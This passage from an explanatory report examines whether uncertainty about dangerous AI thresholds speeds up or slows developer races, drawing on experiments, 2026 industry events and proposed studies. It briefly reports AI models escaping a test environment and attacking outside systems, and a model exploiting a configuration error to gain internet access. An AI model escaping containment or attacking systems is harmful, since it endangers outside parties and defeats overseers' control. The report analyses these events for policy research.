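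Part of that reversal may arise because players who like Unsafe development move faster and so more often end up in front, which could hide a real tendency for followers to take risks. Followers also had a reason besides fear to choose Unsafe development. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up could collect the extra points from Unsafe development without risking one.

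The experiment gives some support to Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that a follower who can see the leader's position will give up the most safety, but this support comes from analyses the experimenters had not planned. The experiment can't show whether uncertainty about the end speeds up a race, because every pair faced the same stopping rule. Choosing Unsafe also didn't make the race end sooner, whereas faster AI research presumably brings the threshold closer.

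In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. They compared the histories of 60 players from each model with those of the 340 people.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Strongest predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's previous choice |
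| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's previous choice |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% | Maximum risk, in two of the three |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but for no easily identifiable reason. Claude Opus 5 chose it almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Individual models also behaved more uniformly than people. Pham and colleagues sorted the histories into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, but nearly all of the two Claude models' histories fell into two, both of which began with mutual restraint.

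In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 87 and 84 percent of the time, so being behind made little difference. Instructions mattered much more than position. Telling a model to be very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way.

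It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time. The comparison with people covers only the first five rounds, which every race was certain to reach, so it provides little evidence of how either group reacts once the next round may be the last.

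### When the goal may be impossible

In *Information Provision in Dynamic Contests*, Mostagir, Chen and Yeckehzaare had 360 students compete in pairs to solve two puzzles in a row. In each puzzle, they had to choose items worth at least a target amount without exceeding a weight limit. The first to solve both won $5 and the other got nothing, but anyone could quit and try an easier puzzle for $1. The second puzzle always had a solution, but players knew that the first puzzle had a 0, 20 or 40 percent chance of being impossible. The experimenters made it impossible by setting the target slightly too high. Because such puzzles are hard, players who were stuck couldn't tell whether there was no solution or they just hadn't found it.

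This is close to the models in which failure makes firms pessimistic. To isolate the effect of doubt, Mostagir and colleagues looked only at contests in which the first puzzle had a solution. Where players saw each other's progress immediately or not at all, a 20 percent chance that the first puzzle was impossible made players 10 percentage points more likely to quit it, and a 40 percent chance made them 20 points more likely. The 40 percent chance also caused a 23-point drop in the probability that at least one player would solve the puzzle.

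These results support the prediction that doubt makes people give up. But the doubt also lowered the average chance of success, as it does in Hussain's model, so the results don't isolate the effect of uncertainty. A fair comparison would need another group whose puzzle was certain to have a solution but was hard enough to give them the same average chance of success.

Players also behaved differently depending on what they could see of their rivals' progress. Some saw at once when their rival solved the first puzzle, some saw nothing until the contest ended, and some were told in advance when they would find out. The table compares each of the other two rules with seeing nothing when the chance of impossibility was 40 percent, again counting only solvable puzzles.

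| Outcome | Rival's progress visible at once | Rival's progress revealed at a set time |
|---|---|---|
| A player quits the first puzzle | No difference | 18 points lower |
| At least one player solves it | 12 points higher | 15 points higher |
| Both solve it, if at least one does | 29 points lower | No clear difference |

Mostagir and colleagues were testing a theory from Bimpikis and colleagues, which predicted nearly the opposite for progress that is visible at once. Under that theory, players should give up sooner when neither succeeds, and a rival's success should encourage the follower. In the experiment, followers mostly quit when their rival moved ahead. Mostagir and colleagues suggest that followers may have concluded that their rival was simply better at puzzles. The prize may also have been too small to make catching up worthwhile, which would fit Dosis and Muthoo's model, where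 a follower carries on only if the prize is large enough.

Players quit least when the announcement was set for an intermediate time, at about the time by which half to 60 percent of contests without information had produced a first solution. The announcement gave players a reason to wait, and some solved the puzzle while waiting.

*Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation* (Deck and Kimbrough, 2017) reports a simpler experiment in which participants drew chips from a bag instead of solving puzzles. Each of the 56 participants could try up to twice to draw a winning chip, giving up $6 per attempt. There was a 20 percent chance that the bag contained no winning chips. A $40 prize went either to the first to succeed or in equal shares to everyone who succeeded. Results of the first attempt were either public or private.

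Suppose a good bag gives a 70 percent chance of success per draw. (Deck and Kimbrough varied this chance, and the example is this reference's own.) A player who has failed once should value a second draw as follows:

- If results are public, the rival has failed too and the winner takes all, a second draw is worth $4.80. Two failures have lowered the chance that the bag is good from 80 to 26 percent.
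- If results are private and the winner takes all, it is worth only $3, because the rival may already have won.
- If results are private and successful players share the prize, it is worth $8.30. A rival's success would now be good news, since it would mean that the bag was good and half the prize was still available.

Only the last is worth giving up $6 for. As the theory predicted, Deck and Kimbrough found that private results with a shared prize encouraged the most attempts. But private results also did better than public ones when the winner took all, contrary to the theory. Seeing a rival fail may have discouraged people more than the theory predicted.

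The two experiments seem to conflict on whether players should see each other's progress, probably because the players saw different things. In the chip game, a public result could be a definite failure. In the puzzle contests, players who had made no progress could see only that their rival was also still on the first puzzle, and Mostagir and colleagues think this encouraged them to continue. AI developers are more like the puzzle solvers, since they can usually see that a rival is still trying but not that it has failed.

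Deck and Kimbrough's experiment tests how people learn from failure. It can't show whether more doubt would have changed their effort, because the chance of a bad bag was always 20 percent. Each participant also made decisions under every rule in the same order, although they could go back and change earlier answers.

### When the line brings disaster

Experiments on climate cooperation come closest to a proper test of uncertainty. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, had 500 students play in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15.

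The threshold averaged 150 chips in every treatment, but in all except one, players knew only the range it would fall in, with every value in that range equally likely. Because the average was fixed, the experiment isolates the effect of the range's width.

| Threshold, in chips | Groups that avoided disaster | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 4 for certain, and 6 with at least a 30% chance | 80% |
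| Between 140 and 160 | None | 55% |
| Between 135 and 165 | None | 46% |
| Between 100 and 200 | 1, with a 7% chance | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed where the theory said it would. An expensive chip costs its owner €0.95 after the €0.05 it earns back. If the range is R chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/R, which is worth €15/R to that player. Contributing is therefore worthwhile only if

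15/R > 0.95, or R < 15.8

So a margin of error of only about 5 percent either side of 150 was enough to undermine cooperation. The limit would be wider if disaster were worse. With a loss of €150 instead of €15, the same formula would give a range of 158 chips. People who expect an AI disaster to be catastrophic could therefore cooperate despite far more uncertainty about where the danger lies, but only if they would bear enough of the loss themselves.

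In an earlier experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*) found that uncertainty about where the threshold for disaster lay weakened cooperation, but uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not.

These results fit the earlier argument, based on *Racing to Ruin*, that rivals can be safer when they know where the danger line is. But the experiments can't test the race itself. Players each contributed once, all at the same time, so nobody could gain a lead, watch a rival stop or take comfort from having come this far safely. When the range of possible thresholds was wider, players also had to contribute more to be completely safe, because they had to meet the highest one. And there was no prize for crossing the danger line.

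### An experiment that would separate the predictions

Laboratory experiments have tested some of the predictions of the race of random steps, but not its main one about uncertainty. According to Mostagir and colleagues, an experiment Zizzo published in 2002 found that leaders invested significantly more than followers only when they were very far ahead, although followers did invest less as the gap grew. In a later best-of-three contest, leaders put in more effort than followers. Neither experiment varied how much players knew about the distance to the finish.

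A better experiment would have pairs of players buy chances to move forward, with each chance costing more than the last. The first to finish would win a prize and the other would get nothing. Some pairs would know that the finish was three steps away. Others would know only that a coin toss had put it either one or five steps away, so the average would still be three. Pairs would start either level or with one player ahead, and each player would see either both positions or only their own.

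The memoryless race and the models of learning have no intermediate steps, so testing them requires a second version of the experiment, in which one success wins. The experimenter would vary the chance of success, first keeping its average the same and then keeping the average wait the same. A third version would add a shared loss at the finish line and let players choose when to stop. The predictions below compare uncertain players with players who know the average, and the percentages come from the earlier examples for each model.

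| Model | Level rivals at the start | If nobody has won yet |
|---|---|---|
| Random steps | About 60% more effort | Less effort after the first step |
| RAND's game, same average number of rounds | No change | No change |
| One-off contest, same doubt for both | No change | Does not apply |
| Memoryless race, true chance revealed first | 4% less effort if the average chance is the same, 2.5 times as much if the average wait is | No change from the start |
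| Learning from failure | No change if the average chance is the same, 2.8 times the effort if the average wait is | Effort keeps falling |
| Danger line | Stop later if a lead is valuable enough, otherwise sooner | Caution grows if each safe step makes the line more likely to be near |

Giving one player a head start would help distinguish a rational response from a fear of losing. In the random-step model, uncertainty about the finish raises a follower's effort much less than it raises the effort of tied rivals. If followers in the experiment reacted more strongly than tied rivals, fear of losing would explain their effort better than the value of the next step.

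Hiding the players' progress from each other should make effort decline more gradually. If both players can see every step, effort should drop as soon as someone takes the first step without winning. If they see only their own progress, a player who hasn't moved has to judge the distance to the finish from the fact that the race is still going. By the time the two would on average have completed one step between them, that player should put the chance that winning takes only one step at about 38 percent, down from 50. The player may also begin to suspect that the rival is ahead, as in Kocourek's model, and ease off for that reason too.

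The experimenter would need to compare effort at each stage of the race, not just the average over whole races. The random-step model predicts more effort at the start but slightly less per step overall, so someone who looked at the average alone could conclude that uncertainty only slowed the race. Half of the uncertain races would also end at the first step, so that treatment would need about twice as many pairs to produce the same number of races that continue to a second step.

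## What AI developers did in 2026 and what would tell the predictions apart

An experimenter can control what players believe about the threshold, but nobody can do this with AI companies, whose beliefs changed during 2026 along with everything else. An event from that year supports the idea that uncertainty speeds up the race only if developers hurried because the threshold might have been close, and the idea that uncertainty slows it only if they eased off because luck or doubt had made speed less rewarding. Much of what happened that year fits neither explanation.

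### Offers to slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would join it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange, which they take as a sign that each firm wants to slow down only if its rivals do. The exchange is therefore evidence about trust, but it supports neither prediction about uncertainty, since both men could have given the same answers if they had known the exact date of the threshold.

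In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to the statement, the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, and every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but they didn't ask for a slowdown itself.

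The letter fits both predictions. Its signatories describe a race in which fear of rivals keeps everyone from slowing down, but they also treat not knowing what comes next as a reason to prepare ways to slow down. Because they mention the nearness of runaway self-improvement together with uncertainty about it, we can't tell which worried them more. Signing also required little of them and committed no employer to anything. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary.

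### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI did slow down that summer, for a different reason. In July some of its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked outside systems. In August the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet higher safety standards, as quoted in Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold, but smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

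Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and nobody may overtake. He acknowledged that AI developers had no formal agreement to do the same, so a company that paused could not be sure of keeping its place.

The pause doesn't clearly support either prediction. OpenAI had just learned that its models could escape. It had also determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of ability in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the danger-line model, news of such dangers raises the disaster rate and makes a firm stop sooner, even if the firm is no less certain about when the threshold will come. The pause does count against the strongest version of the race story, in which no developer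 ever risks losing time, because OpenAI paused for two weeks without waiting for anyone else.

OpenAI stopped again in September, halting training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, teams of AI agents searched OpenAI's research systems for ways out, and the company fixed the weaknesses they found. Like the earlier pause, this one followed an incident and fits neither prediction.

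### September's appeals and the White House accord

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, argued for slowing AI progress enough for safety work to keep up. The four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and that Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the direction.

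Others still wanted to move faster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who in August stressed the importance of accelerating American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals. It also quotes President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins. Both statements fit the view that coming second in the race would be harmful, but neither man said that uncertainty about how near runaway self-improvement is was a reason to hurry.

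At the White House on 29 September, the labs signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. Two months later, Ya Libnan found no new laws and no real enforcement.

These statements support neither prediction unless the companies act on them. A promise to hold back has no effect in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, but in a coordination game it can help even if no one can enforce it. The January exchange suggests a coordination game, but a company that planned to race regardless would have good reason to say the same things.

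### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's decision that autumn was different because, according to Amodei, it was not a reaction to any incident. The company delayed the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, pretraining, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in a second essay, saying the company wanted better security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match human intentions), according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

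Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from work on its models' abilities to work on safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow, as UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reported. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to research more capable ones. Amodei asked Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. He compared the rule to the control rods in a nuclear reactor because it would keep the loop of AI improving AI from running too fast.

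*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the essay as calling six weeks "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead. However, Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which will make up for part of the delay.

Outsiders can't check any of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that new Claude models still came out on 22 September and 9 November. But it also notes that Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in a prospectus filed on 26 October. A false statement there would have carried legal risk, so the company probably did postpone something.

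This event looks more like a race slowing down than any other in 2026, but it doesn't fit the usual reasons why uncertainty would weaken effort. Amodei thought that AI might soon be able to build its own successors, which is the opposite of the pessimism in the learning models. He didn't suggest that the threshold might not exist or that luck had made speed less rewarding. Anthropic behaved more like a firm nearing a danger line, which may slow down because the line is close, whether or not it is sure where the line is.

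The same essay also gives a reason to race. Amodei rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. The blogger thezvi replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set an example of responsible practice, and that this pulls other companies into both races. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek a deal with China. But if China was determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. So even someone who wants to stop may decide how fast to go based on a rival's speed, which makes it important to know that speed.

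It isn't clear how Anthropic's rivals responded to the delay. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The first came out before Anthropic's prospectus revealed the delay, and the others must have been in preparation for some time, so Google may not have been using the delay to get ahead. The releases fit intensification only in the loose sense that Google did not slow down.

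Some race models predict that a developer will slow down when its rival does. In the memoryless race with a discovery rate of 0.10, a developer whose rival permanently halves its effort reduces its own by about 7 percent (a calculation made for this report), because it is less likely to lose the prize soon.

### Money, law and other explanations

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest amount on record. If it wanted the money because the threshold might be close, this would be good evidence of intensification. But AI companies also need computing power to serve customers, so their spending rises with their revenue even if their leaders aren't thinking about the threshold. Total spending is weak evidence about the race unless we know how much of it goes to research.

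Developers can also have financial reasons to slow down. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argued that each more powerful model costs much more than the last, so investors can more easily see a path to profit if a company doesn't spend billions on an endless race. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, disagreed with the calls to slow down. UA.News, which reports both views, notes that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for Nvidia. A developer could therefore slow down to save money, and a supplier could object to protect its sales, whatever either believes about the threshold.

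Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's second essay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, as Tech Trenches points out, so we can't tell from the rise whether investors saw the delay as a sacrifice.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, accused Amodei of seeking rules that large companies could afford to follow but startups could not. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that companies usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, whereas this debate is public. Sacks's accusation suggests a selfish motive for asking Congress for rules, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic would postpone its own training, since that delay would put no burden on startups.

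Antitrust law may also have discouraged companies from pausing together in 2026, so the lack of a joint pause doesn't show that they preferred to race. Competitors that agree to slow down together may be accused of forming a cartel, and OpenAI asked lawmakers whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

The hardest problem is that the threshold also seemed to be getting nearer. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. A developer that believed this estimate would expect to reach the threshold sooner. If it then worked harder or became more careful, we couldn't tell how much of its response was due to uncertainty rather than to the threshold seeming nearer.

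### Is it a race yet?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argued that there was not yet a race to AGI. By their definition, an actor is racing if it makes decisions about frontier AI primarily to reach AGI faster than others. They pointed out that governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, that talent was still moving between leading labs and countries, and that developers were letting anyone download many frontier models. They thought all of this would be quite unlikely in a real race.

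*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, co-written by Matthew Rendall, argues that it is "far from clear" that the United States and China are racing, citing less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. That argument still seems reasonable. China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports, for example by allowing China to buy Nvidia's H200 under certain conditions.

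The argument is weaker for companies. Commercial rivals can race hard while hiring each other's staff, and giving away a model can be a way to win customers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked for OpenAI before joining and then resigning from Anthropic, accused both of rushing towards self-improving superintelligence. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that getting there first was not its only goal, but a company could delay for six weeks and still be racing for the rest of the year.

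Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people may race even when their incentives don't reward speed, just as several cities might each hurry to pull a wooden horse through its gates without knowing whether it held treasure or enemies. This matters for any test of race models, because they calculate what would be in a developer's interest. If developers hurried in 2026 because they misjudged that interest, their behaviour could contradict a model that described their incentives correctly.

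### Observations on which the models disagree

The next table shows how developers in each model would behave as a race went on. The predictions for RAND's game assume that developers revise their estimate of the arrival chance and can change pace.

| Model | After a long wait without crossing the threshold | After a rival's milestone | Leader compared with follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless race | Same effort | Model has no milestones | Same effort |
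| RAND's game | Restraint gets easier if holding back pays in the meantime, harder if speed does | Model has no milestones | Nobody leads |
| Random steps | Less effort if an early finish had seemed likely, steady if every step is equally likely to be the last | Follower eases off | Leader works harder |
| One-off contest | Does not apply | Less safety if it shows that the rivals are close | Follower gives up more safety |
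| Learning from failure | Less effort | Doubtful follower may work harder if the prize is large enough | Follower quits if the prize is too small |
| Danger line | More caution if the line must now be near, less if survival suggests that the technology is robust | Follower may gain more by continuing | Leader has more reason to stop, because only its progress adds danger |

A rival's milestone is probably the most useful of these, because milestones happen often and the models predict different responses from the follower. In the random-step race, if each developer has three steps left and both know where the finish is, a rival's success reduces the follower's effort by more than a third, from 0.30 to 0.19 (this report's calculation). In the learning models, the same news can encourage a follower that had doubted whether the goal was possible.

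A possible example came in 2026. After reports that Claude had solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, publicly expressed concern about letting AI control society. To test the models, we would need to know whether Meta's researchers then received more or less computing power, and whether those researchers had doubted that AI could do such work.

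Comparing how hard leaders and followers work is a less decisive test. The leader works harder in the random-step race, but the follower often works harder in Doraszelski's model, where past research keeps contributing to progress. A study would first have to establish how much a developer's earlier work still helps it when it reduces its effort.

Nobody has tested the predictions in the first column on AI companies, because those companies have not had a long period without visible progress. If they do, the learning models predict that effort will fall even without an accident or a drop in revenue. Such a slowdown would be much better evidence for those models than the pauses of 2026 are.

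The other two observations are about information.

| Model | Forecasts spread out but keep the same average | Verified information about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless race | Slightly less effort if the average yearly chance is unchanged, much more if the average wait is | No effect |
| RAND's game | Same as a more distant AGI if the average chance per round is unchanged, no change if the average wait is | Restraint gets easier |
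| Random steps | Level rivals work harder at first if the average number of steps is unchanged | More effort if the rivals are level, less if they are far apart |
| One-off contest | No change if all share the doubt | Less safety if the rivals are close, more if they are far apart |
| Learning from failure | No change at first if the average yearly chance is unchanged, much more effort if the average wait is | Failures discourage, successes may encourage |
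| Danger line | Later stop if a lead is valuable enough, otherwise an earlier one | Restraint usually gets easier, but slightly better monitoring can break an agreement |

In November Pachocki proposed that leading developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better), and agree not to go below a set score until safety monitoring catches up. OpenAI put GPT-4 at 0.91 and its latest models below 0.8, according to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026). Pachocki conceded that companies calculate perplexity differently, and that better reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score.

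If the companies solved these problems and published comparable scores, and Amodei is right that they are rarely more than a few months apart, the scores would show a close race. In a one-off contest where a small lead counts for a lot, that would make developers cut safety. In the danger-line model, the same scores would help them hold each other to an agreed limit. The two models therefore have opposite implications for whether to publish, and how developers used their computing power and testing time afterward would help show which was right.

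### A study of real developers

A field study would start with a list of dated disclosures that could change what developers believe, such as a rival's test scores or an outside estimate of its progress. The dates should come from the companies' own documents where possible. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates OpenAI's September incident to 2 September, but an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October must have begun around 20 September. An error of that size could make a response appear to come before its cause.

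An independent group would also survey the same employees every three months, and again after important disclosures. It would ask each person:

- how many more major models they expect before the threshold;
- how likely a crossing is within a year;
- by what date they would put the chance at 10, 50 and 90 percent;
- how likely it is that nobody ever crosses.

The researchers could use the answers to separate nearness from spread and check which average had stayed the same. Some people think the threshold may be out of reach, so they have no finite average wait. For them, the study would have to compare average yearly chances instead, or the number of steps assuming the threshold can be reached.

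The researchers would then look at what rivals did in the following three months, using a calculation of this kind:

change in research share = a × (change in nearness) + b × (change in spread) + (usual change for that company) + (change common to all companies)

The research share is the part of a company's computing power that it uses to make more capable models. If b is positive, companies put a larger share into research as their beliefs spread out. A second version would replace the research share with the number of days a company spends testing a model before using it internally or releasing it. The last term removes the effect of anything that influences every company equally, such as a new law. That includes news that changes every company's beliefs by the same amount, so the study would have to rely on news that changed some companies' beliefs more than others'. Periods just after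 a safety incident would need a separate analysis.

Such a study could detect large effects but probably not small ones. Suppose there are five companies and 12 disclosures a year, half of which widen beliefs without changing the average. Suppose also that a company's research share typically varies by five percentage points from quarter to quarter for unrelated reasons. If the companies vary independently, the study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about 3.6 points. If they all move together, the effect would have to be about 8 points for the same chance of detection. For a company that uses half of its computing power for research, the memoryless race's 4 percent reduction would be only 2 points, while the random-step race's 60 percent increase would be 30 points.

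Most of the data the study needs is not public.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Release dates, statements and signed agreements | Public | When rivals could have learned something |
| Prospectuses and financial reports | Public for listed companies | Total spending, revenue and some delays |
| Perplexity scores | OpenAI has published some | Progress, if companies calculate them in the same way |
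| Planned and actual training dates | Developers | How long a pause really lasted |
| Computing power for research, safety and customers | Developers | Effort put into speed |
| Testing time before internal use | Developers | Safety given up for speed |
| Employees' beliefs about the threshold | The employees themselves | Nearness and spread |

Companies are unlikely to share these figures with each other, and sharing them could raise the same cartel concerns as a joint slowdown. An outside evaluator could collect the figures and publish only percentage changes, after a delay of several months. METR has already reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic, so such access is possible. Amodei's proposal for evaluators with "employee-like access" to every frontier developer would make collecting the figures much easier.

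The researchers would have to choose survey participants at random rather than rely on people who have already spoken out, because employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* may be more worried than their colleagues. They would also have to keep in touch with participants who changed jobs, because some of the most worried may leave, as Coxon did.

They could also run a small experiment within the survey. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would see only the average of a set of forecasts, and the other half would see the same average and a wide range. Each participant would then divide a fixed amount of computing power among research, safety and customers. Recent accidents, revenue and how near the threshold seems would affect both groups equally, so a difference between their answers would be due to the range. The executives who set the budgets would have to take part, because most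 employees have little say in how a company uses its chips.
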